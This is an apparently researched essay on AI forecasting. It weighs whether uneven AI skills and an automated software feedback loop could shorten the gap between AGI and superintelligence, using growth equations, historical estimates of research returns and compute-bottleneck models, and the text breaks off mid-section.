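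About two weeks before the Navier–Stokes result, Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that proof is only one layer of mathematics. Eminent mathematicians once spent roughly half their working lives on numerical calculation, which computers took over in the twentieth century. Over the past 40 years, software has taken over most of the rearranging of equations and finding of integrals. Neither change ended mathematics. Computers are now taking over proof too, but Ord places two skills above it: asking the right questions and opening new fields. The Navier–Stokes result doesn't contradict his argument, because people had posed that question long before.

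Finding good questions is a separate skill because there are too many bad ones. There are more mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. Ord imagines a machine that could settle any true statement in a microsecond. If it worked through the possibilities one by one, it would not get to Erdős's question about points before all the stars had burnt out. A mathematician has to find the important questions without generating most of the others.

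Ord also tries to measure how much of a discovery lies in the question:

information in a yes-or-no question = information in the theorem − 1 bit

If a theorem contains 200 bits of information, the question of whether it is true already contains 199 of them, and the answer adds the last. This shows that a question can contain a lot of information, but not that questions are harder to find than answers, because bits don't measure effort. Mathematicians failed for decades to find the one bit that settled Navier–Stokes.

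Ord's examples of new fields are more persuasive. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians began to study spaces with more than three dimensions, curved spaces and the jagged shapes now called fractals. Ord says someone could have explained the key ideas to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand. Yet nobody thought of them for two thousand years, so the difficulty can't have been a lack of earlier results to build on.

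Ord says there is very little evidence on whether AI has these skills, because nobody has a good benchmark for the quality of mathematical questions. Without one, developers also have no good reward to train on, so he doubts that models have the skill unless they picked it up by reading mathematics or learning to prove things. He adds that AI may acquire it very quickly. The result on Erdős's question about points may be a sign that AI already has something similar, since the proof linked two areas of mathematics not known to be connected. Ord finds this impressive but notes that a person who knew both areas might have seen the link too.

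### Whether AI research is like the mathematics AI does well

Patel replies that Ord's point can be turned around, because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask deep questions or found new fields. He thinks those skills matter even less in AI research. Mathematicians mostly want to understand things, and they value an obscure conjecture for the theory it may lead to. AI companies want training methods that work, and Patel says the past decade and a half of progress has needed little new theory. He therefore thinks that solving thousands of small problems would be enormously valuable in machine learning, even though it would do little for mathematics.

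His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already seen that a technique called attention made it easier to split training across many chips and to carry information across long passages. A tireless AI that knew all the neighbouring fields might have combined these ideas into the transformer sooner.

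This is easy to say afterwards, when everyone knows which pieces to combine. Euclid had the pieces of the new geometries, but nobody combined them for two thousand years. Persistence can make up for a lack of insight, though, when ideas are easy to test. Anyone who had built a small transformer in 2015 could have compared it with the best translation programs of the day, while no experiment could have shown Euclid that four-dimensional geometry was worth studying.

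How well the analogy holds therefore depends on how much of AI research can be tested easily. Engineering can, because researchers can measure whether code runs faster. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run AI across many chips. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, also has a clear measure called loss, which is how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen.

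Work on training data is also fairly easy to measure. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study Patel did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, comparing training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better ways to filter and generate text, which machine-learning researchers can work on without expertise in other subjects.

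Other parts of AI research look more like the mathematics that AI hasn't mastered. One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, objected that somebody has to define a measure before AI can improve on it. She thinks most of the work of making AGI is turning vague ideas into measures that a model can't cheat. Patel replied that good measures of general ability exist. Besides loss, he suggested counting the open mathematical problems an AI can solve, timing how fast it masters a video game it has never seen, and testing whether an AI trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

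These measures only partly address Wu's point. A lower loss doesn't show which skills a model has gained, and open mathematical problems test what AI is already best at. Unfamiliar video games are a better test because they measure how fast an AI learns, but unlike most jobs, they have a score. The relativity test would need a new model trained only on old texts. Even a good measure can produce results late. Chan and colleagues note that cheap experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, which can take three months or more to train.

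AI researchers also have to choose what to try. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the hard part of their work comes when nobody knows what change to a model's basic design would fix its long-standing faults. He thinks AGI might not arrive much sooner even if AI made programming instantaneous. Lambert likewise expects experiments to become easier without leading to models that are "dramatically different in nature".

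The evidence on AI's research judgement is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI sometimes beat human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. They also describe an automated system that came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But picking the best idea from a list is easier than thinking of it, and workshops usually have lower standards for acceptance than the main conference.

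Of the AI Futures Project's milestones, an Automated Coder mostly needs skills that a computer can check, while a Superhuman AI Researcher also has to choose and interpret experiments. If Patel is right that much of research consists of persistent search, the Superhuman AI Researcher could follow soon after the Automated Coder. If Ord is right, AI could write all of a company's code for years while people still decided what was worth building.

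### The last missing skill

When skills arrive separately, the last one to reach human level sets the date of AGI, and superintelligence works the same way with a higher bar:

AGI date = latest date on which AI reaches human level at any required skill

superintelligence date = latest date on which AI far exceeds the best humans at any required skill

Suppose that only three skills count and that AI masters them on these invented dates:

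| Skill | Human level | Far above the best humans |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 2025 | 2028 |
| Programming | 2026 | 2029 |
| Running a business | 2034 | 2036 |

In a scenario where AGI arrives in 2034 and superintelligence two years later, AI has been far better than any mathematician for six years and any programmer for five by the time it qualifies as AGI. The main reason to think that uneven progress would shorten the gap to superintelligence is that AI would already be superhuman at nearly everything else when its weakest skill reached human level.

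But the weakest skill still has to get from human level to far above it. In the example that takes two years, so the gap is two years. If it took twenty, the gap would be twenty years, however good AI was at mathematics. As long as both milestones require the same skills, the gap can't be shorter than the time the weakest skill takes to improve that much.

AI could well be slow to move beyond human level in the last skills it acquires. Those skills probably come last because feedback on them is slow or unclear, and that won't improve when AI reaches human level. Feedback may get worse, because beyond that level there are no better experts for the model to imitate or for developers to check it against.

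AI could reach general ability quickly if it lacks the remaining skills for a common reason. One possible reason is that AI needs far more examples than people do. Wiblin marvels that a toddler can see one pig and then recognise others that look quite different, including drawings. Ord calls this weakness the "Achilles heel" of deep learning, the method behind current AI. If it is why AI can't run a café, a better learning method might improve many weak skills at once and carry them well past human level, because copies of an AI can pool their experience. General ability would then arrive all at once, but later than progress in mathematics suggested. If each missing skill has its own obstacle, the skills will keep arriving one at a time.

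Uneven skills also make the definition of AGI matter more. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, with superintelligence as the clear air above it. Climbers are certainly inside the cloud at some point, but they can't say exactly when they entered. An article in *Nature* argued in February 2026 that the best AI already counted as AGI, while Ord would set the bar somewhat higher. On the invented dates above, a definition that required only proving theorems and programming would put AGI in 2026, ten years before superintelligence instead of two.

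Whether transformative AI arrives before AGI and superintelligence depends on which skills AI still lacks. If it lacks practical skills, such as running a café, it might still automate scientific research, as Karnofsky's PASTA would, years before AGI. If it can't find good questions or form new concepts, PASTA will be delayed too, because science needs both. AI with narrower skills could still have large effects. Chan and colleagues think AI could be superhuman at cybersecurity and mathematics long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

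### Whether an AI researcher could supply the missing skills

Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, thinks AI only has to master AI research, not every job, before progress takes off. He points out that GPT-6 is still a narrow intelligence, since it can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor, yet it does basically everything much better than GPT-3 did. He thinks this is because learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also worked well for predicting other text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the models later proved useful in many other fields. An AI that was superhuman only at AI research might therefore invent methods that gave its successors all the other skills.

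Reasoning models also support Ord's view. The new training helped in many fields, but far more in mathematics and programming, which is partly why AI's abilities are now so uneven. Another general method could improve every skill and still leave AI weakest at the skills with the worst feedback.

A Superhuman AI Researcher would also need data. As Chan and colleagues explain, AI agents that work on AI can quickly test changes and keep those that speed up their own progress. Advances in biology may have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback. The AI researcher could invent a better way to learn from biological experiments, but it couldn't know the results of experiments that nobody had run. Data on ordinary office work can also be hard to get, even though people produce it every day. Companies could record how their staff work, but Ord says Meta tried this and stopped after employees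 revolted and information leaked.

These shortages matter less for AGI than for superintelligence. Human biologists learn their subject from published work and one career's worth of experiments. An AI that learned as efficiently might match them with little new data, although Ord thinks that some senior jobs take years of experience that reading can't replace. To far exceed the best biologists, an AI would have to learn much more from the same evidence or gather new evidence faster. It could choose better experiments and run more of them at once, but a trial that follows patients for five years would still take five years. Slow fields like biology could keep AGI and superintelligence years apart even if an AI researcher had solved every problem that a computer can check.

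## How automated AI research could carry AGI to superintelligence

Research on AI software has few of the delays that slow biology, and a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately. If AI did all of this research, each improvement would make it better at finding the next one. This software feedback loop is the main reason to expect superintelligence soon after AGI, but it would have that effect only if it sped up rather than faded.

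### Once around the loop

Suppose an AI company has a Superhuman AI Researcher, so it no longer needs people to do its research, and suppose it gets no new chips. The loop then has four steps:

1. Copies of the AI do research on AI software.
2. They find better algorithms, which get the same results from less computation.
3. The company uses the savings to run more AI researchers on the same chips, or to train more capable ones.
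4. The larger or better workforce finds the next improvements sooner.

Todd writes in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that, thanks to better algorithms, the number of AIs a given set of chips can run has more than tripled every year for the past five years. Three years of such progress would turn 10 million digital workers into 270 million. If automated AI research achieved that progress in one year, a company that started with 10 million digital workers would gain 260 million more that year without buying any chips. By comparison, Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold.

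Feedback loops are common in technology. Better computer chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips. But people still do much of the design work, so better tools speed up only part of it. If AI did all the work of improving AI software, every improvement would speed up the whole process.

Step 4 is the uncertain one, because the easiest improvements usually come first. A workforce twice as large may face problems more than twice as hard. According to Todd, the outcome depends on whether doubling the research effort, with the number of chips constant, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. If it does, each doubling of the workforce makes the next one possible. If it doesn't, AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

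### The growth equation

Most papers on the loop adapt a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes its central equation as follows:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- **A** is the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, the same work takes half as much computation.
- **dA/dt** is the speed at which A is rising.
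- **L** is research labour, meaning the number of researchers at work.
- **δ** (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- **λ** (lambda) shows how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 1/2, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way.
- **β** (beta) shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. The larger β is, the more each past improvement slows the next.

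Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the speed of improvement in proportion to the level already reached:

growth rate = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls as A rises. With β at 1/3, each doubling of efficiency takes 26% longer than the one before. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026) note that industries from farming to semiconductors follow this pattern and have sustained steady growth only by putting more and more effort into research.

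Automation changes where the researchers come from. Once AI does all the research, their number depends on how much computing power the company has, C, and on how efficiently its software uses it:

L = C × A

Putting this into the equations gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Since C is fixed, only the last factor changes. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also makes new ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, holds steady if they are equal and slows if λ is smaller. I. J. Good implicitly assumed the first case when he argued that there would be an intelligence explosion.

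Papers on the subject summarise λ and β in a single number, r, but don't all define it the same way. Chan and colleagues use r for λ/β, while Ord uses it for 1+λ−β, the power of A in the equation for dA/dt. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but their values differ. If λ is 1/2 and β is 1/3, r is 1.5 for Chan and colleagues and about 1.17 for Ord. From here on, r means λ/β.

### A worked example

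The growth rate depends on A, and A is itself growing, so the equation also gives the speed at which progress accelerates. If g is the growth rate:

dg/dt = (λ−β) × g²

Solving this shows how long the pace of progress takes to rise tenfold:

t = 0.9 ÷ (g × (λ−β))

Here g is the growth rate at the start. Suppose efficiency is growing tenfold a year when AI takes over the research. The equation uses continuous rates, so g is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. If λ is 1/2 and β is 1/3, then λ−β is 1/6 and t is about 2.3 years.

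By then efficiency has risen a millionfold but the pace only tenfold, because the pace grows as the sixth root of efficiency. The table shows how long each total gain takes, first with these values and then with λ and β swapped, which makes the loop fade.

| Total gain in efficiency | Pace reached if λ = 1/2, β = 1/3 | Years needed if λ = 1/2, β = 1/3 | Years needed at a steady pace | Years needed if λ = 1/3, β = 1/2 |
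|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.5 times the start | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 100 times | 2.2 times | 1.4 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 | 3 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 times | 4.6 times | 2.0 | 4 | 9.5 |
| 100,000 times | 6.8 times | 2.2 | 5 | 15.1 |
| 1,000,000 times | 10 times | 2.3 | 6 | 23.5 |

If superintelligence requires 10,000 times the efficiency of AGI, the gap between them is two years if the loop accelerates and nine and a half if it fades. The size of the required gain also matters less if the loop accelerates. Raising it from a hundredfold to a millionfold then adds about eleven months to the gap, compared with more than twenty years if the loop fades.

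Taken literally, the accelerating case reaches infinite efficiency after 2.6 years, about three months after the pace has risen tenfold. Ord doubts that anyone working on the subject believes this will happen. Such an equation can describe part of the process well and still fail later, just as an exponential curve describes the growth of a bacterial colony until the food runs out.

The infinite result also depends partly on the choice of equation. Ord gives an alternative in which dA/dt is proportional to A × log(A). This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number grew, perhaps because they used one another's findings. Progress would then keep accelerating but never become infinite. It is hard to tell from past data which equation is right, because nobody has observed a research workforce growing this fast.

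The starting pace matters as much as λ−β does. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many models and tests on one scale, estimates that the most efficient models improve about ninefold a year (range: threefold to fortyfold). The pace in the example would take 4.9 years to rise tenfold at the threefold rate, which Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* uses for algorithms, and a year and a half at the fortyfold rate. AI might also make research much faster before it takes over completely. If the pace had already tripled by then, every time in the table would be a third as long.

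### What past research shows about r

If efficiency has grown steadily while the research workforce grew steadily too, the extra researchers must have just made up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case r is a simple ratio:

r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

For example, if efficiency doubles every year and research input doubles every two years, r is 2. The method measures what human researchers achieved and assumes that AI researchers would face the same returns, so it doesn't require AI to have done any research.

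In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill applied this model to computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and language models. They measured research input by the number of papers published in each field, and output by existing estimates of efficiency growth. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1, with the highest for language models.

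The uncertainty is large, though. Ho and Whitfill think there is a 90% chance that the true value for language models is between 1.07 and 3.21. The ranges for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below 1, so the same data are compatible with a loop that fades.

Counting a field's papers also misses relevant work from other fields. Language models use "residual connections", which let information skip over layers of a network, an idea that drew heavily on computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out that vision research, but adding every vision paper would overcount the effort, since most did nothing for language models.

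Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Each year, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models grew about threefold. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, and got an r just under 1. But OpenAI also benefits from research it doesn't pay for, especially at universities. Inputs there have probably grown more slowly, so counting them would lower the growth of total input and raise r.

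The two methods therefore put r on opposite sides of the threshold. The estimates slightly favour acceleration, because three central values are clearly above 1 and one is barely below it, but all of them could be too high because computing power grew rapidly throughout the period. Chan and colleagues point out that some of the progress these methods attribute to researchers may not have been possible without the extra chips. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if research needs computing power as well as labour, holding computing power fixed could cut r to a third of its estimated value, which would put every estimate below 1.

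Other omissions could make the estimates too low. Most cover only pre-training and leave out later training and the software that lets a model use tools, both of which have improved AI a great deal.

### From r to a date

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how quickly a fully automated loop would accelerate. They averaged the central estimates for the three fields, which gave 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of efficiency would raise the growth rate by 31%, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. The growth rate would rise tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

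This is faster than the worked example, even though r is lower (1.39 instead of 1.5), because r determines only whether progress accelerates. How fast it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, which is 0.39 here and 0.17 in the example. Because the difference is larger in Chan and colleagues' loop, progress becomes ten times faster after efficiency improves about 360-fold, compared with a millionfold in the example.

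Historical data constrain the difference λ − β much less than the ratio λ/β. When efficiency and research input both grow steadily, λ = 1.4 with β = 1 fits the data just as well as λ = 0.7 with β = 0.5. The averaged λ of 1.40 is also odd. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones's model normally limits λ to 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work.

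The table keeps Chan and colleagues' ratio and starting pace but uses lower values of λ. Its times come from the formula in the worked example, which gives 15 months for their values. They got 17 months by rounding up to nine doublings and allowing a full 4.5 months for the first.

| λ | β | Time until progress is ten times faster | Gain in efficiency needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.2 years | about 360-fold |
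| 1 | 0.72 | 1.7 years | about 4,000-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 3.5 years | about 15 million-fold |

The forecast of a tenfold pace within a year and a half is therefore less certain than the claim that progress would accelerate. If doubling the number of researchers made progress only 1.4 times as fast, the same evidence would imply that the tenfold pace is more than three years away.

More fundamentally, the model may not suit an automated AI company. Economists built it for whole economies, where research input and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but such a company might multiply its researchers by hundreds in a few years. Jones's equation doesn't limit how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it predicts that enough of them could make any amount of progress in any length of time. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work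 on OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes. Experiments take time to run, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version of the model in which the current state of the software limits the benefit of adding researchers, but this version is harder to fit to data.

Ho and Whitfill think further statistical work on old data will add little, and they want experiments instead. One would randomly assign researchers different amounts of computing power and compare what they discover. Another would measure how much of the past gain in efficiency came from better training data. If most of it did, they would think an explosion less likely. Patel and Han found that better data improved pre-training more than better model designs did, which by that reasoning is evidence against the loop. However, an automated researcher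 could also improve the methods that filter and generate the data.

### Whether efficiency can improve that much

Even if λ is greater than β, the loop will stop when no large improvements are left. The pace it reaches before then depends on the total gain available:

pace compared with the start = (total gain in efficiency)^(λ−β)

If AI software could become at most 1,000 times more efficient, progress would reach about 15 times its starting pace with Chan and colleagues' values, but only about three times with the values in the worked example.

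Past gains are roughly as large as the loop would need. By one widely used estimate, better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Cunningham and colleagues report a smaller gain for the fixed target of matching GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. By 2026, training such a model took 700 times less computation than in 2019. That is about 2.5-fold a year, well below the tenfold in the worked example. The price of *running* a model at a given level of ability has dropped faster. Chan and colleagues cite 9-fold to 900-fold falls a year, depending on the task, though cheaper hardware accounts for part of them.

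Some of these gains may not have been possible on a fixed set of chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models, removed modern improvements one at a time and measured how much extra computation each model then needed to perform equally well. Most improvements individually cut the computation needed by less than half. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Even after adding other improvements from published research, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain in small models.

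They found most of the missing gain by comparing models of different sizes. The transformer replaced an older design called the LSTM, and its advantage grows with the amount of computation. It needed about 8 times less computation than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the scale of 2017's models the advantage was about 77-fold. By their reckoning, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. (These figures for large models are extrapolations, because the largest model they trained had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns.)

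Much of what looked like steady discovery may have been a few big discoveries whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips. With the number of chips fixed, those benefits would stop growing. This seriously weakens forecasts that extend the old trend to a millionfold gain on existing hardware.

But it doesn't rule out large gains. The biggest AI companies already train models at enormous scale, so a new design as important as the transformer could deliver its full benefit immediately. The loop would need a series of such discoveries. Small refinements would help much less, since few of them seem to save much and their savings overlap. That weakens Patel's argument that AI could make rapid progress by solving thousands of small problems, unless persistent search also occasionally finds another design as important as the transformer.

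Nobody knows how many such discoveries remain. Ord warns that an intelligence explosion could stop well before the limits of intelligence itself, for several possible reasons. The best possible neural network may be far less capable than the best possible program of some other kind on the same chips. Training data may lack information about many subjects, especially knowledge that people rarely put into words. The AI that starts the loop may have weaknesses that its successors inherit.

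Researchers at Forethought, an Oxford institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, have tried to account for both the acceleration and an eventual limit. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked in a 2025 paper whether automating AI research would cause a software intelligence explosion at all. Davidson and Houlden then estimated its size in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) by running a model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. By Todd's summary, the loop would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and might compress as many as ten.

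In the worked example, the last year before the pace reaches ten times its starting level contains about four years of progress at the old pace, so the Forethought estimate is not extreme by the standards of these models. If getting from AGI to superintelligence would take three years at the pace before automation, it would take about one year on the central estimate.

The estimate is only as reliable as its figure for how much efficiency can still improve. Davidson and Houlden got that figure by asking various people how software could become more efficient than the human brain and to guess how large the gains would be. They call the resulting limits "especially speculative". Some readers argued for a much wider range, which would make a very dramatic explosion more likely. A wider range should also include lower limits, which would make the loop more likely to stop early.

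### More efficient is not the same as more intelligent

If L = C × A, doubling the efficiency of software doubles the number of researchers without making any of them cleverer. Ord therefore says that models like this describe an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", and that we still lack a real model of an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill give the example of GPT-2, arguing that even infinitely many copies of it would arguably have little effect on the world.

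Ord suggests treating the efficiency model as a lower bound, because AI researchers could always work on making AI more intelligent instead of cheaper, and presumably would when that was more useful. This is a good argument about how much research would get done, but it doesn't establish a minimum for how intelligent the resulting AI would be. A company with a billion expert-level researchers may or may not be able to build something far better than an expert.

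More efficient training can lead to more intelligent AI if a company uses the computation it saves to train better models. If a new algorithm can train today's model with a tenth of the computation, the company can use the original amount to train a model with ten times today's effective compute. Chan and colleagues model this by assuming that the number of "effective researchers" rises in proportion to training efficiency, whether the company runs more AIs or better ones. They call this assumption potentially questionable.

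Cunningham and colleagues don't assume it. They treat efficiency and capability as separate quantities, and measure how strongly the first affects the second and how strongly capability then affects research. If s is the percentage rise in effective research labour that comes from a 1% rise in efficiency, their condition for acceleration becomes:

λ × s > β

The standard model sets s at 1. With λ at 1/2 and β at 1/3, the loop speeds up only if s is above 2/3. If a 10% gain in efficiency added only 5% to effective research labour, s would be about 1/2 and the loop would slow down.

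The value of s could be higher than 1 if no number of ordinary researchers can replace a genius, because more capable AIs would then be worth more than extra copies. It could be lower than 1 if intelligence has grown much more slowly than effective compute, which Ho and Whitfill think is plausible. It could also change as AI improves. A loop might accelerate for a while and then fade, because the same efficiency gain may not always add as much research ability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that feedback is currently too weak for progress to accelerate without more people or chips, but that it is getting stronger.

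Intelligence is difficult to measure directly because it has no natural unit. Even in chess, which has a good scale, the speed of progress depends on how one measures it. The best programs have recently gained about 47 Elo points a year, which is linear growth in Elo. Because Elo is logarithmic, the same gain means that, ignoring draws, a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent rise by about 31% a year, which is exponential growth. Progress in intelligence could likewise accelerate on one reasonable scale but not on another. So a tenfold rise in the pace of efficiency gains doesn't show that AI is becoming more intelligent ten times as fast.

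Some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system's reliability reaches 100%. METR's measure of task length has a similar weakness. An infinite task length would mean perfect reliability at the kinds of computer work in the test, but the system could still be slow to learn or uncreative, and another system might solve much harder problems.

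Efficiency may be a measure of this kind. Ord points out that even unlimited effective compute might not make current methods good at tasks where nobody can reliably score the answers. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding better algorithms, from the broad capabilities that the rest of the economy needs. The loop can keep going by improving only the narrow ones, so AI could become a Superintelligent AI Researcher long before it became a superintelligence.

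How far automated AI research must go to produce superintelligence depends on the definition. On Todd's account, an AI no cleverer than the best people could qualify because it works faster and its copies share what they learn. Automated research could produce this just by making expert-level AI cheaper and faster. If superintelligence instead requires each AI to be far better than the best human at virtually every task, forecasters need further evidence that more efficient software improves judgement in fields that AI can't practise on a computer.

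## What could slow or stop the software feedback loop

The equation behind most forecasts of the loop contains only researchers and ideas. AI research also needs chips for experiments, people to do what AI can't yet do, months of training for each new model, and useful training data. Adding more AI researchers doesn't automatically supply any of these. A shortage might only delay superintelligence, or it might stop the loop from accelerating at all.

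### Too few chips for experiments

AI research involves much trial and error. Researchers train models with and without a change, and the results help them decide what goes into the next big model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. If a company gained millions of AI researchers but no new chips, many of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

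How much this would matter depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another, with higher values meaning easier replacement. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more computing power per researcher. When σ is 0, research needs researchers and computing power in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs a driver for every car on the road.

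The standard formula is the CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". If K is the computing power for experiments, L is research labour and both have equal weight, it is:

research output = (½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1/2, all the powers equal −1 and the formula becomes much simpler:

research output = 2 ÷ (1/K + 1/L)

Suppose K and L both start at 1, so output is also 1. With the same chips, output rises to 1.82 with ten times the labour and 1.98 with a hundred times. As L grows without limit, 1/L approaches zero and output approaches 2, so unlimited research labour would at most double research output.

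The ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1, as Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out.

| σ | Most that unlimited labour can multiply research output |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 times |
| 2/3 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 1 or more | no maximum |

These ceilings set a minimum gap between AGI and superintelligence. Suppose getting from one to the other would take three years at the pace before automation, and that the pace is proportional to research output. The minimum gap would then be eighteen months with a ceiling of 2 and about five weeks with a ceiling of 32.

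Once research output reaches its ceiling, progress slows because new ideas keep getting harder to find. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that when σ is below 1, the loop can explode only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion by themselves.

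Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations of staff numbers, pay, computing power and its price, each for one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to pay, and the companies responded by using much more of it per employee. This gave an estimate for σ of 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace computing power and there is no ceiling.

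They then changed one assumption. Perhaps researchers need experiments that are close in size to the largest training runs, so that the useful quantity is:

near-frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ compute used to train frontier models

Here x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small models. If they can learn what they need from a model trained with a thousandth of the computation, x is 1,000. Better algorithms don't allow more of these experiments, because they improve the experiments and the frontier models equally. Frontier training runs grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, yet companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power. With this assumption, Whitfill and Wu got a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero,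 more AI researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power each company used for research, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Their model is supposed to show how much the number of near-frontier experiments matters, but this assumption keeps that number constant apart from changes in x. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies a ratio of nine to one, though it may define research differently. Using the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio were constant, but it probably changed over time.

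The optimistic result also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power. When they calculated it differently, their estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is too close to 1 to show whether there is a ceiling. With equal weights, 0.89 would imply a ceiling of around 300 times, which is so high that it would hardly matter.

The main question is whether experiments have to grow along with frontier models. Forethought argues they don't. Training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is a good argument, but Gundlach and colleagues' finding about the transformer weakens it. If the benefits of old discoveries grow with scale, efficiency could have kept rising even if researchers were discovering less. Chan and colleagues point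 out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that AI researchers might find ways to do it better.

Forethought also finds the lower ceilings hard to believe. Eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher, and the median answer was six times. That is three times the ceiling for σ = 1/2, even though it assumes nobody better than today's best researchers. AI researchers may overrate talent. But the economic estimates that put σ well below 1 come mostly from other industries. In those industries, extra workers are no cleverer than the existing ones and the ratio of labour to capital only about doubles, whereas the loop could multiply research labour by many thousands.

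Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. In that range, the CES formula implies that a thousandfold rise in labour would make research 10 to 32 times as fast. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

A fixed number of chips also limits the size of training runs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve r, which must exceed 1 for the loop to accelerate, and put all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below 1. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this argument suggestive but its evidence shaky. It adds that some analyses have underestimated how fast software improves, and correcting this would make an explosion look more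 likely.

### Work that AI can't do

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of work and AI learns to do 90 of them. Even if AI does its part instantly, ten hours of human work remain, so the project can go at most ten times as fast:

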